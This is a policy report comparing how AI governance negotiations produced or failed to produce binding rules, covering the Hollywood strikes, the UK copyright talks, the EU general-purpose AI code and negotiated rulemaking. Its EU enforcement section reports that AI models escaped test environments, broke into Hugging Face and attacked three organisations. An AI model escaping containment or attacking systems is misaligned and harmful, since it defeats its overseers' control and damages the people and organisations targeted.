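The face recognition talks continued without the privacy groups, whose departure did the companies little harm. Film and television studios could not do without writers and actors so easily. In 2023, Hollywood's unions went on strike for months and won enforceable AI rules. British rights holders and AI developers, who faced no comparable loss, began negotiating a voluntary copyright code the same year and failed to agree. The prospect of loss does seem to have mattered, but the strikes did not settle the main question in the British talks, which was how far companies may use existing work to train AI.

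### How a strike can make a deal possible

A party has no reason to accept terms worse for it than its no-deal outcome, which is what it gets if the talks fail. Two parties can therefore settle only if some set of terms is better for both than no deal.

Suppose an AI clause would cost the studios $50 million over the life of a contract and is worth $30 million to the writers. The studios would want at least $50 million in return, perhaps through smaller pay rises, and the writers would give up no more than $30 million. No deal is possible. Now suppose that refusing the clause would lead to a strike costing the studios $40 million and the writers $15 million:

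| | Least the studios would accept in return | Most the writers would give up | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strike | $50 million | $30 million | No |
| Strike | $10 million | $45 million | Yes |

The clause costs the studios the same as before, but refusing it now costs them more. A deal is possible whenever the clause's value to the writers, plus what both sides would lose in a strike, is at least the clause's cost to the studios. Here the value and losses total $85 million (30 + 15 + 40), and the clause costs $50 million. If a short strike cost each side only $5 million, the total would be $40 million, which is too little for a deal.

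Even when a deal is possible, reaching it may take a long time. In this example, the studios want a concession close to $45 million and the writers want to give only $10 million, so they may fight over the difference for months, as Fearon's argument implies.

### The British copyright talks

The British government had already tried to help AI developers by proposing a copyright exemption for text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large collections of works. It abandoned the plan after opposition from the creative industries. In March 2023 it instead promised a code of practice by that summer, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK AI and copyright voluntary code of practice dropped* (2024).

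The working group first met on 5 June. Asian Lite's *UK shelves proposed AI copyright code* (2024) names Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Stability AI, the BBC, the British Library and the Financial Times among the organisations consulted. The voluntary code was meant to make data-mining licences easier to get while protecting rights holders. If the talks failed, "legislation could be considered", according to the UK government's *The government's code of practice on copyright and AI* (2023). Neither AI companies nor rights holders could tell from this whom a new law would favour.

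On 6 February 2024 the UK government announced in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* that the group of rights holders and AI developers would not be able to agree on an "effective voluntary code". According to the announcement, rights holders wanted to keep control over their work and developers wanted easy access to high-quality data, but it does not specify which terms they had disputed.

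Both sides had some reason to think they could do better outside the talks. Many rights holders believed that the law already required a licence. But according to Linklaters' *UK fails to agree AI copyright code of practice*, they could not enforce their rights without knowing which works developers had used. Some were already in court, including Getty Images, a photo agency that had sued Stability AI in London in 2023.

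Developers could train their models in countries with looser copyright laws, and Parliament might still give them the exemption. OpenAI had told a House of Lords committee that training without copyrighted material would be "impossible", according to World IP Review's *UK fails in bid to create AI voluntary code as talks collapse*. A company that believes this would be reluctant to sign a code that lets rights holders refuse the use of their work.

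When both sides are optimistic about winning, they may not settle even if going to court is expensive. Suppose a court victory would be worth £100 million to rights holders, who think they have a 70% chance of winning. If the case would cost them £5 million, they will refuse any settlement below £65 million. Developers who think the rights holders have a 40% chance, and would also spend £5 million, will pay at most £45 million. If legal costs were £20 million each, rights holders would accept £50 million and developers would pay up to £60 million, so the two sides could settle.

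Andana Streng, a lawyer at Addleshaw Goddard, said that expecting AI companies to produce a voluntary code was "always doomed to fail", according to City AM's *AI code of conduct 'always doomed to fail' say UK lawyers*. Her judgment benefits from hindsight, but the government had given the participants little reason to fear a collapse in the talks.

### Neither side has won since

The developers' optimism looked justified at first, because in December 2024 the government proposed a copyright exception that would let them train on any work unless its owner opted out. Most of the 11,520 responses to the consultation opposed it. Many repeated template letters, so the total is a poor measure of public opinion. Some AI companies and researchers also objected, because other countries' rules were looser.

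Parliament was meanwhile arguing over whether to make developers disclose their training data, and as a compromise it required the government to write a report (Fairhurst, 2026, *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*). The *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (UK government, 2026), published on 18 March, dropped the opt-out exception as the preferred option but did not replace it. The government found "no consensus" and decided to wait for more evidence from court cases, licensing deals and technical standards, including signals for web crawlers. Even on labelling, which most respondents accepted in principle, they disagreed about work that people had made with some help from AI.

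Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* called for a legal duty to disclose training data. The government replied in August 2026 that it was still considering what role transparency should play. In October the chair of a parliamentary committee had to ask which minister was now responsible for the subject. She also asked when the government would begin a consultation on digital replicas that it had planned for that summer (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

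The courts haven't settled the matter either. DLA Piper (2026) notes that Getty dropped many of its most important claims at trial, including the claim about training itself, because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. It lost most of what remained in November 2025. A year later it took the case to the Court of Appeal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

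The delay probably suits developers better than rights holders, because developers can keep training abroad. But the government also reports a growing market in licences for AI training. A large publisher that can sell its archive directly needs a code less, whereas an individual illustrator may have no buyer to negotiate with.

### What the 2023 strikes won

In Hollywood the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP) negotiates for the major studios. Before the writers' strike began in May 2023, it rejected the union's AI proposals and offered annual meetings about technology. The strike lasted 148 days, according to the Writers Guild of America's *WGA Negotiations* (2023), and ended with detailed rules:

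- AI cannot count as a writer, and companies cannot use its output to reduce a writer's credit.
- A company must tell writers if material it gives them came from AI.
- Writers may use AI if the company agrees, but the company cannot make them use it.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days that year. The main AI terms in the resulting contract concerned digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a performer's voice or likeness. A studio generally needed the performer's consent to create or use one. If a studio took a replica made during a production and used it in a new scene that would have taken the actor two days to film, it had to pay the actor for two days. A studio that wanted to use a "synthetic performer", which looks human but does not depict any identifiable actor, had to notify the union and bargain over it.

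The unions can enforce these terms. If a company breaks a clause and the two sides cannot resolve the dispute, the union can take it to a neutral arbitrator, whose decision binds both. The British code would have had no similar process unless its signatories had agreed to one.

The writers' contract preserved their union's ability to challenge AI training on their scripts but did not ban the practice, as DLA Piper (2023) explains. Neither side conceded anything on whether such training was allowed.

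### The 2026 renewals

Both unions renewed their contracts in spring 2026 without striking. *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* (Ulaby, 2026) reports that the writers needed less than a month of talks. The actors negotiated for five weeks, paused while the studios dealt with the writers, and settled on 2 May, five days after talks resumed. Screen Daily reports that 91.4% of the actors who voted approved the deal. Both contracts last four years instead of the usual three.

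The table compares the AI terms, mainly using the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) and the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*.

| Subject | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writers' credit and disclosure | Rules listed above | Unchanged |
| Replica made from ordinary footage, without a scan | Coverage unclear | Same protections as a scanned replica |
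| Replica that the studio did not create | Consent; pay open to negotiation | Consent; at least the standard day rate, plus residuals (payments for reuse) where a live performance would earn them |
| Using a replica to dub an actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
| Synthetic performers | Notice and bargaining | Also a test of "significant additional value", with damages that can exceed an actor's pay |
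| Licensing past work for AI training | Writers kept the right to challenge training | Notice to the union and a discussion on request |

Observers had expected the actors to demand that studios using synthetic performers pay into a fund whatever a human would have earned. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that people called this the "Tilly Tax", after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. Studio sources said it was unacceptable because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

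A studio must show that a synthetic performer would add significant value compared with both a human actor and a digital replica of one. If a stunt is too dangerous for a person, for example, the union can ask why a replica of a paid actor would not do. The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", so an arbitrator may have to. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects the process to take about a month, and that delay could discourage a producer with a filming schedule. The possibility of damages above an actor's pay also matters, because otherwise a studio that lost would owe only what it would have spent on an actor anyway.

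The actors' contract also affects the next negotiation. During a strike, studios may not use a performer's replica if that use would require consent and the performer could refuse to work. Without that rule, studios might keep some productions going with replicas, so a strike would cost them less and be a weaker threat.

AI training is still mostly unresolved. The actors' clause applies when an unaffiliated company pays a studio for a licence to train a commercial AI system that the public can use. The studio must notify the union and, if asked, discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any". The union has no right to refuse the licence or receive a share of the fee. A studio that trained a private model on its own films would apparently not have to give notice under this clause.

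The writers' other priority was their health plan. It had lost $122 million from its reserves in two years, according to TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP*, and the studios agreed to contribute an extra $280 million. The union may have accepted weak terms on AI training to get that money.

### Does cost explain the difference?

The British and Hollywood talks differed in too many ways for a simple comparison to show that the cost of failing to agree decided the results. The change in the studios' position during 2023 is better evidence. Their alliance offered the writers' union annual meetings in May and accepted enforceable rules in September, while the union and the labour law stayed the same. The largest change between those months was the writers' strike, although the actors had also walked out in July and everyone had gained five months' experience of generative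 AI.

A strike is also harder to avoid than some other deadlines. Colorado's legislators could postpone their AI law's effective date, but the studios could not end a strike without the union.

The number of parties could explain much of the British failure. One alliance and one union could trade pay, health contributions and AI terms within a single contract. The British group had to satisfy technology companies, broadcasters, newspapers and a national library, and it was negotiating only one subject, which left little else to trade. The library might want easier copying for research while a newspaper wanted to charge for it. Even a unanimous code would not have bound developers outside the group.

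Labour law also helped. It requires the studios to bargain in good faith with the unions, though not to agree, and it makes the resulting contract enforceable. It also lets a union set minimum pay for everyone it represents, whereas competing publishers that fixed a common licence fee could break competition law. These rules may not produce agreement by themselves, since they were already in force when the studios offered only meetings. But they made it possible for the unions to strike and to win an enforceable contract by doing so.

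Disputed legal rights probably explain whether parties settle on AI training as much as cost does. Hollywood's negotiators left training unresolved despite having few parties, labour law and two long strikes. They settled matters that the studios controlled directly, such as who gets a writing credit and when to scan an actor. On training, each side could still hope that a court would agree with it, much as in Britain.

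SAG-AFTRA's 2025 contract with advertisers complicates this explanation. The two sides agreed without a strike, yet SAG-AFTRA says the contract prohibits training AI on performers' data without their consent. The contract also includes a payment similar to one the studios later rejected. An advertiser that uses a synthetic performer alongside a human one must pay 1.5 session fees plus pension and health contributions, according to DLA Piper (2025).

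So negotiators can agree on training, sometimes without a strike. The possibility of a strike may have been enough for the advertisers. They may also have had less to lose than the studios, because a studio can sell access to a large film library, while an advertiser mainly wants to use the finished commercial.

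## How did the EU's code for general-purpose AI reach specific measures?

AI developers in the EU faced pressure from the AI Act, which from August 2025 would require those behind the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the models' risks, whether or not anyone had agreed on a code of practice. In the year before that date, 13 independent experts turned the Act's general duties into a code with reporting deadlines counted in days. But the code still lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable.

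### How the experts drafted the code

Legislators kept the Act's duties broad because detailed rules for AI could be out of date before they took effect. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, explain that European standards bodies would normally supply the details but were too slow to meet the August 2025 start date. The Act therefore provided for a code to fill the gap.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, organised the work. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the main steps:

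1. The AI Office invited participants in July 2024. Nearly 1,000 attended the opening session that September, including model providers, companies that build on their models, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics.
2. It appointed independent experts to chair four working groups. One was the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the international scientific report on AI safety.
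3. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote a draft, discussed it with the groups, took written comments and rewrote it. They published three drafts before the final version.
4. In each round they also met model providers in separate workshops, because the code was mainly for those companies.
5. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed the final text and endorsed it.

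Participants did not vote on the wording, and none of them had a veto.

The third draft came out about a month late, on 11 March 2025. According to the legal analysis *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, the chairs wanted to reflect the feedback and make the text legally sound. The final version was due in May and arrived on 10 July, just over three weeks before the duties began. By then the Commission counted more than 1,000 contributors.

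### Deadlines, reports and outside testers

The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk". Soder and Prović report that the drafters expected this last group to include 5 to 15 companies at any time.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, set four deadlines for telling the AI Office about a serious incident:

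| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The deadline for the first report runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. If it finds out on 3 March that attackers used its model to break into a bank, the report is due by 8 March. A reasonable suspicion of involvement also counts, so the company cannot wait for proof. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The company may depart from these deadlines only in "exceptional circumstances".

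A company must also complete a full risk assessment before it releases a model. It identifies the risks, tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. By the release date, it must send the AI Office a report with the test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The samples give officials some way to check how the company interpreted its results. The company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if it has already sent an interim version and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith.

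After release, the company must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model and, for most models, to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing personal data, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. However, the company sets the criteria for selecting evaluators, and the code requires only an "adequate number" of them.

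The copyright chapter also has a rule that outsiders can check. Signatories commit to obeying a website's robots.txt file when they collect training data. If a newspaper finds in its server logs that a signatory's crawler copied pages the file disallowed, the newspaper has evidence of a breach.

### Companies still set their own thresholds

These rules are precise about who must report, to whom and by when, but much less precise about which risks a company may take.

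For each major risk, a company must define tiers based on what its model can do. Samwald and colleagues require the tiers to be measurable and at least one to be above the model's current abilities. The company must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and add a safety margin. It may develop or release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

Suppose two companies test whether their models help novices plan a dangerous laboratory procedure. One considers the risk unacceptable if 20% of novices succeed, and the other sets the limit at 40%. Both limits are measurable, but a model that helped 30% of novices succeed would fail only the first company's test. The AI Office could tell the second company that its justification was poor, but it could not cite a required limit because the code doesn't set one.

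The code relies heavily on words such as "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art". Its glossary defines best practice as whatever providers of these models accept as the best method. Providers therefore help set the standard that the AI Office applies to them, though a single provider that tests less than its rivals would be easy to identify.

The code is still stricter than the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised safety frameworks that no regulator had a right to see in full. Under the code, companies give the AI Office an unredacted framework within five business days of approving it.

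Even some of the more procedural measures need interpretation. In October 2026, more than a year after companies had signed the code, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on the commitment that covers who inside a company is responsible for risk. According to the report, the measure that defines those responsibilities most needed clarification. The report includes a detailed checklist for that measure.

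### What happened to whistleblower protection

The drafters considerably weakened at least one contested measure, the protection of whistleblowers. Soder and Prović note that earlier drafts included it, and the March 2025 draft had a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who reported systemic risks to the authorities. They add that the final text refers only to the EU's existing whistleblower directive, which probably would not protect employees in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

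The final text contains slightly more than that. It requires companies to promote a "healthy risk culture" and lists seven possible signs of one. They include telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year and not punishing anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks. But these are only examples, so a company could claim to have met the requirement by pointing to other signs, such as senior managers explaining the safety framework to staff.

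The chairs also dropped key performance indicators, which would have measured how well a company carried out each commitment. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they told participants not to expect any in the final version and said they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. This leaves officials with fewer fixed measures for judging the additional documents they receive.

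The number of safety commitments fell from 16 in March to 10 in July, partly because the drafters merged some of them. For example, the duties to send frameworks and model reports to the AI Office became parts of other commitments.

### What signing does

The code is voluntary, and breaking it is not an offence in itself. If a company sent an incident report on the twelfth day instead of the fifth, the AI Office would have to show that the company had broken the Act, which requires reports "without undue delay". The missed deadline would be strong evidence, but the company could still argue that the delay was reasonable.

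A signatory can use the code to demonstrate that it complies with the Act, but Samwald and colleagues state that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The code therefore carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard, which creates a legal presumption of compliance. The Act lets companies rely on a code only until such a standard exists.

Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance by other means. The Commission considers commitments under the code when it sets fines. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But regulators might first pursue companies that had made specific promises and broken them, according to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*.

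### Who signed and who refused

By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* had given a higher figure in August 2025. At least one small company has since disappeared from the list for unclear reasons. No major Chinese developer is on it.

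Meta refused to sign, saying the code would restrict innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, also argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. The company said it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the rules harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an overreach. Google signed everything, although it too was worried about the effect of the EU's rules on innovation.

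This split matters especially to copyright holders because Meta and xAI, which both train large models, have not made the code's promise about robots.txt. The Act still requires both companies to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.

### Complaints about the process

Kaplan's complaint about overreach was common in the industry. *The AI Act’s GPAI Code* describes how companies said the code should add nothing to the Act's explicit requirements, while civil society groups wanted stronger measures such as mandatory outside assessments.

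The companies' argument is weak on incident reporting, where the drafters put a number on an existing duty. It is stronger on risk culture, because the Act does not mention anything like the anonymous staff surveys that the code gives as an example. The formal reply is that signing is voluntary, but this is only partly convincing if refusing attracts extra scrutiny. Bertuzzi reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

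Companies could also complain that they had little control over the wording. Participants had only 27 days, over Christmas and New Year, to comment on the second draft, and 19 days to comment on the third. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs acknowledged that they also had little time between receiving comments on the first draft and publishing the second.

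Civil society groups made almost the opposite complaint. Corporate Europe Observatory, which had also criticised the standards committee, argued that the separate workshops gave model providers privileged access. The Commission answered that these companies were the code's "main addressees" and that the AI Office was making the discussions transparent. When the code came out, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, recommended it to companies as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. This may have reassured companies, but it did little to address the complaint about privileged access.

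The drafters needed to know how developers test models, but that does not explain why other participants had no comparable sessions. Critics are also partly right that the drafters weakened the code, since the changes to whistleblower protection and performance indicators benefited companies. But the drafters kept the incident deadlines and the evaluators' access to models with few safeguards, both of which companies had little reason to want.

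### Why the legal backstop mattered

*The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* (Héritier and Lehmkuhl, 2008) offers a general explanation for results like this. Companies are more likely to agree to regulate themselves when a legislature credibly threatens to pass a law they would like less, or when a regulator is ready to intervene. This legal backstop gives them more to lose by refusing to cooperate.

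The EU's backstop was unusually strong because the law had already passed. If the code had failed, companies would have had the same duties with less guidance on how to meet them, and the Commission could have written common rules itself. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €50 billion in sales could owe up to €1.5 billion. The British government's threat in its copyright talks was much vaguer.

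The backstop also changed what people argued about. Companies could no longer avoid a duty to report incidents by rejecting the text, so they had a reason to help make the reporting rules workable. Whistleblower protection had less support in the Act's rules on models, which may be why it was weakened to an example. This fits the theory, although a single measure is weak evidence for it.

A backstop is not enough by itself. The same Act also backed the harmonised standards, but they were late and the EU postponed the related duties. The code's drafters had an advantage over the standards committee because they did not need national bodies to approve each document.

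They also had an easier task in some ways. Soder and Prović found that governments and companies had already converged on main elements such as risk management, model testing and cybersecurity, and that the required framework resembles documents OpenAI and Anthropic had already written. Signing therefore required less new work from those two companies than from a developer without such documents. The legal backstop is probably the best explanation for why companies accepted deadlines and a regulator's access to their reports, which the earlier pledges lacked.

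### Enforcement by December 2026

The Commission could not enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers from them that the office expects companies either to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If he is right, the code is becoming the standard even for companies that refused to sign it. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU, so he has seen the requests from the companies' side.

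Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. These companies had either failed to publish the required summary of their training data or not answered earlier informal questions. The Commission had provided a template for the summary, so the companies knew what to publish, but many had not done so properly.

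The AI Office soon faced a harder case after two incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said one of its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (Gao, 2026). But Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. It is unclear whether OpenAI met the code's five-day deadline.

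In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By mid-October the AI Office had found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and had sent both companies formal questions (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*). In November it also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies report, because the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations.

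The Commission had not opened a formal investigation into OpenAI or Anthropic by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing one into each company and might begin in December or January. Both companies have faced scrutiny even though they signed the full code.

The main legal dispute is about scope, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law covers a model that escapes from a test. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk.

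The code's wording favours the Commission here. Signatories accept that they should assess risks and report incidents throughout a model's life, including development before release. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act or obstructing its enforcement, so the code cannot extend the law to research that legislators chose to exempt.

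## Which process designs have yielded binding, specific commitments?

The EU code combined a legal backstop with drafters whom no participant could veto. Few other processes had both. Some that lacked one or both still produced binding, specific rules, while others had only one and did not.

The table compares 16 processes. Its last column gives rough ratings on Abbott and colleagues' scales of obligation and precision.

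| Process | Who drafts | Decision rule | If talks fail | Deadline | Legal backstop | Scope | Obligation / precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollywood contracts, 2023 | Studios and one union at a time | Both sides agree | Strike | Contract expiry | Labour law | One industry, with AI training left open | High / high |
| Landmine treaty, 1997 | Willing states | Two-thirds majority | Weaker existing rules | December 1997 | None | One type of weapon | High / high |
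| Colorado working group | Governor's appointees, then legislators | Unanimous vote, then majority | 2024 law applies | June 2026 | 2024 law | Whole law, minus the duty of care | High / moderate |
| California's SB 53 | A senator, after expert advice | Majority, then governor | Voluntary frameworks continue | No outside deadline | None | Largest developers | High / moderate |
| EU general-purpose AI code | Independent chairs | Chairs decide | AI Act applies anyway | August 2025 | AI Act | General-purpose models | Moderate / high on reporting, low on risk limits |
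| Council of Europe convention | Governments | Consensus sought, two-thirds allowed | National laws | No outside deadline | None | Most public uses, companies partly | High / low |
| EU harmonised standards | Experts from national bodies | Weighted vote | Duties postponed | April 2025, missed | AI Act, later postponed | Ten subjects | Unfinished |
| AI Preferences | Volunteer editors | Rough consensus | Existing robots.txt | August 2025, missed | None, but fear of later laws | Two uses, after cuts | Low / moderate |
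| White House accord, 2026 | One company's chief executive | Each company chooses | Bad publicity | December 2026 and January 2027 | None | Six companies' safety controls | Low / moderate |
| Seoul company pledge | Each company writes its own framework | Each company chooses | Bad publicity | February 2025 | None | Severe risks | Low / low |
| Seoul threshold plan | Ministers | Each government chooses | No shared thresholds | February 2025, missed | None | Severe risks | Low / low |
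| Autonomous weapons talks | Chair, then states | Full consensus | Existing laws of war | 2028 | None | All such weapons | Undecided / low |
| Colorado task force | 26 members, in public | Consensus sought | 2024 law applies | February 2026, later moved | 2024 law | Whole law | None / low |
| US face recognition talks | Companies and advocates | Consensus sought | Business as usual | No outside deadline | Little federal law | All commercial uses | Low / low |
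| New York City task force | Officials and outsiders | Consensus sought | City carries on as before | Late 2019 | None | Almost any software that aids decisions | Low / low |
| British copyright code | AI companies and rights holders | Both sides agree | Disputed existing law | Summer 2023, missed | Vague threat | Text and data mining | No text |

Only the first five produced rules that are both enforceable and fairly specific. The EU code barely qualifies, since it is enforceable only through the AI Act.

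### Patterns and exceptions

The table can suggest explanations but can't prove them. Even if each of its six design features had only two possible values, there would be 64 combinations, and the table has only 16 rows. Several features usually changed at once, as they did between Colorado's two groups. The table also includes these cases because they attracted attention, so it leaves out quiet successes and talks that never started. Anyone filling it in already knows how each process ended, which can bias the entries.

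Legal backstops have had mixed results. An existing law helped the EU code, but the prospect of one hindered AI Preferences. The effect depended on what participants gained by blocking the text. A developer that blocked the code would still have had the same duties under the law, whereas a participant who blocked the "AI use" category left legislators with one less definition they could make compulsory.

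Europe's harmonised standards and Colorado's early talks also had a backstop, but legislators postponed it in both cases. A backstop therefore seems to help when the duty will take effect on time whether or not the text is finished. Two processes succeeded without a backstop. California's legislature could simply pass a law, and the states that wrote the landmine treaty already wanted a ban.

In four of the five successes, someone could finish the text over a participant's objection: the chairs in Brussels, the legislatures in Colorado and California, and a two-thirds majority in Oslo. In Hollywood, the fifth, either side could refuse, but refusing meant a strike. Elsewhere, the lack of a veto was not enough to produce binding, specific commitments. European standards bodies vote, and summit hosts can publish whatever they like. But hosts can't make governments sign, so they have a reason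 to write undemanding texts.

Four of the five successful processes had a deadline, but so did nine of the other 11, so having one hardly separates the two groups. The difference may be whether anyone could easily move the date. The IETF moved its deadline, while the studios could not easily move theirs. Colorado's second deadline is an exception, since legislators could have moved it too.

Most of the successes also dealt with few parties or one narrow subject, though Colorado's Act covers employers of every size. Narrowing the subject was not enough in the face recognition talks, where even the privacy groups' most limited proposal failed. The successful negotiators usually removed or delegated the part they could not agree on. Hollywood left AI training open, Colorado dropped the duty of care, and both SB 53 and the EU code let companies set their own risk thresholds. But AI Preferences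 also removed its most disputed category and still hasn't finished.

### Does unanimous drafting work better?

In US negotiated rulemaking, an agency forms a committee of affected companies, citizens' groups and its own staff to draft a regulation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* (2006), a committee normally has at most 25 members and must agree unanimously unless it chooses another rule. The agency can then propose the committee's text, take public comments and issue a final regulation, but it doesn't have to accept what the committee wrote. Negotiated and ordinary regulations have the same legal force, so comparing them is a better test of consensus drafting than comparing a treaty with a pledge.

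Supporters expected negotiation to save time and prevent lawsuits. Coglianese (1997) checked both claims in *Assessing Consensus* and found 67 negotiated rulemakings that federal agencies had announced by the end of 1996. Agencies had abandoned 13, not yet finished 19, and issued final rules in 35. Those 35 took 835 days on average. The quickest, on drawbridges over the Chicago River, took 179 days, and the slowest, on protecting farmworkers from pesticides, took almost seven years.

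An earlier study compared four negotiated rules at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) with the agency's other substantial rules and found that the negotiated rules took 11 months less. Coglianese looked at all 12 negotiated rules the EPA had completed and found that they took 1,013 days on average, compared with 1,108 for the earlier study's wider sample. This three-month gap may not be real, because he started counting when the EPA announced the negotiations, which left out months of preparation. If the EPA had also finished its three pending negotiated rules at the end of 1996, the average would have been 1,129 days. The median was also lower for the completed negotiated rules, at 777 days compared with 872, but that advantage also disappears once the pending rules are included.

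Opponents challenged six of the 12 negotiated EPA rules in court. That is half, compared with 26% of all EPA rules issued from 1987 to 1991 and 35% of significant rules issued under two major environmental laws from 1980 to 1991. A Clinton administration review had credited negotiation with cutting the share of rules challenged from 80% to 20%, but Coglianese found no analysis behind the 80% figure.

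The sample is small, with only twelve rules. If the true rate of court challenges to negotiated rules were 35%, six or more of the twelve would be challenged by chance about one time in five. At the advertised rate of 20%, that would happen only about one time in 50. The study is therefore good evidence against the promised benefit, but weak evidence that negotiation causes lawsuits.

Unanimous agreement on the committee did not prevent later objections from members or outsiders. After the EPA negotiated a rule on cleaner petrol, the American Petroleum Institute, which had a seat on the committee, sued because the final rule would have made refiners' confidential data public. A trade association for tanker trucks, which had no seat, objected that its members would be liable for faulty fuel they carried. In Colorado, companies and consumer groups also reopened the argument over scope after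 the working group's unanimous vote.

Philip Harter, a lawyer whose 1982 article had turned the idea into a workable procedure, replied to Coglianese in 2000. He objected to how Coglianese had measured time, said the study ignored differences between lawsuits, and argued that speed and litigation were the wrong tests. *Reg Neg Redux* (Schuck and Kochevar, 2014) quotes Harter as saying that negotiated rules "tend to be both more stringent and yet more cost-effective to implement" because the people affected contribute practical knowledge.

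Harter relied on interviews with participants in EPA rulemakings. Freeman and Langbein (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, report that participants in negotiated rulemakings learned more, thought the rules were better and were more satisfied than participants in ordinary ones. Smaller groups found the process disproportionately expensive, but this did not seem to give richer groups more influence over the result. This finding is consistent with the face recognition talks, where a lack of staff was not the privacy groups' main problem.

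*Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (Coglianese 2001) answered that Harter had no credible evidence that negotiation produced better rules. Participants' approval is poor evidence of a rule's quality, since a committee could be pleased with a rule that costs everyone else money. But Harter's point about knowledge has some support, and Coglianese did not set out to measure it.

Both sides also had to account for how agencies chose which rules to negotiate. Under the law, agencies should negotiate when few interests are involved and consensus looks likely, which should have made negotiated rules quicker and less contentious than average. Harter's side replied that some of the EPA's negotiated rules were likely to be slow or end up in court under any procedure.

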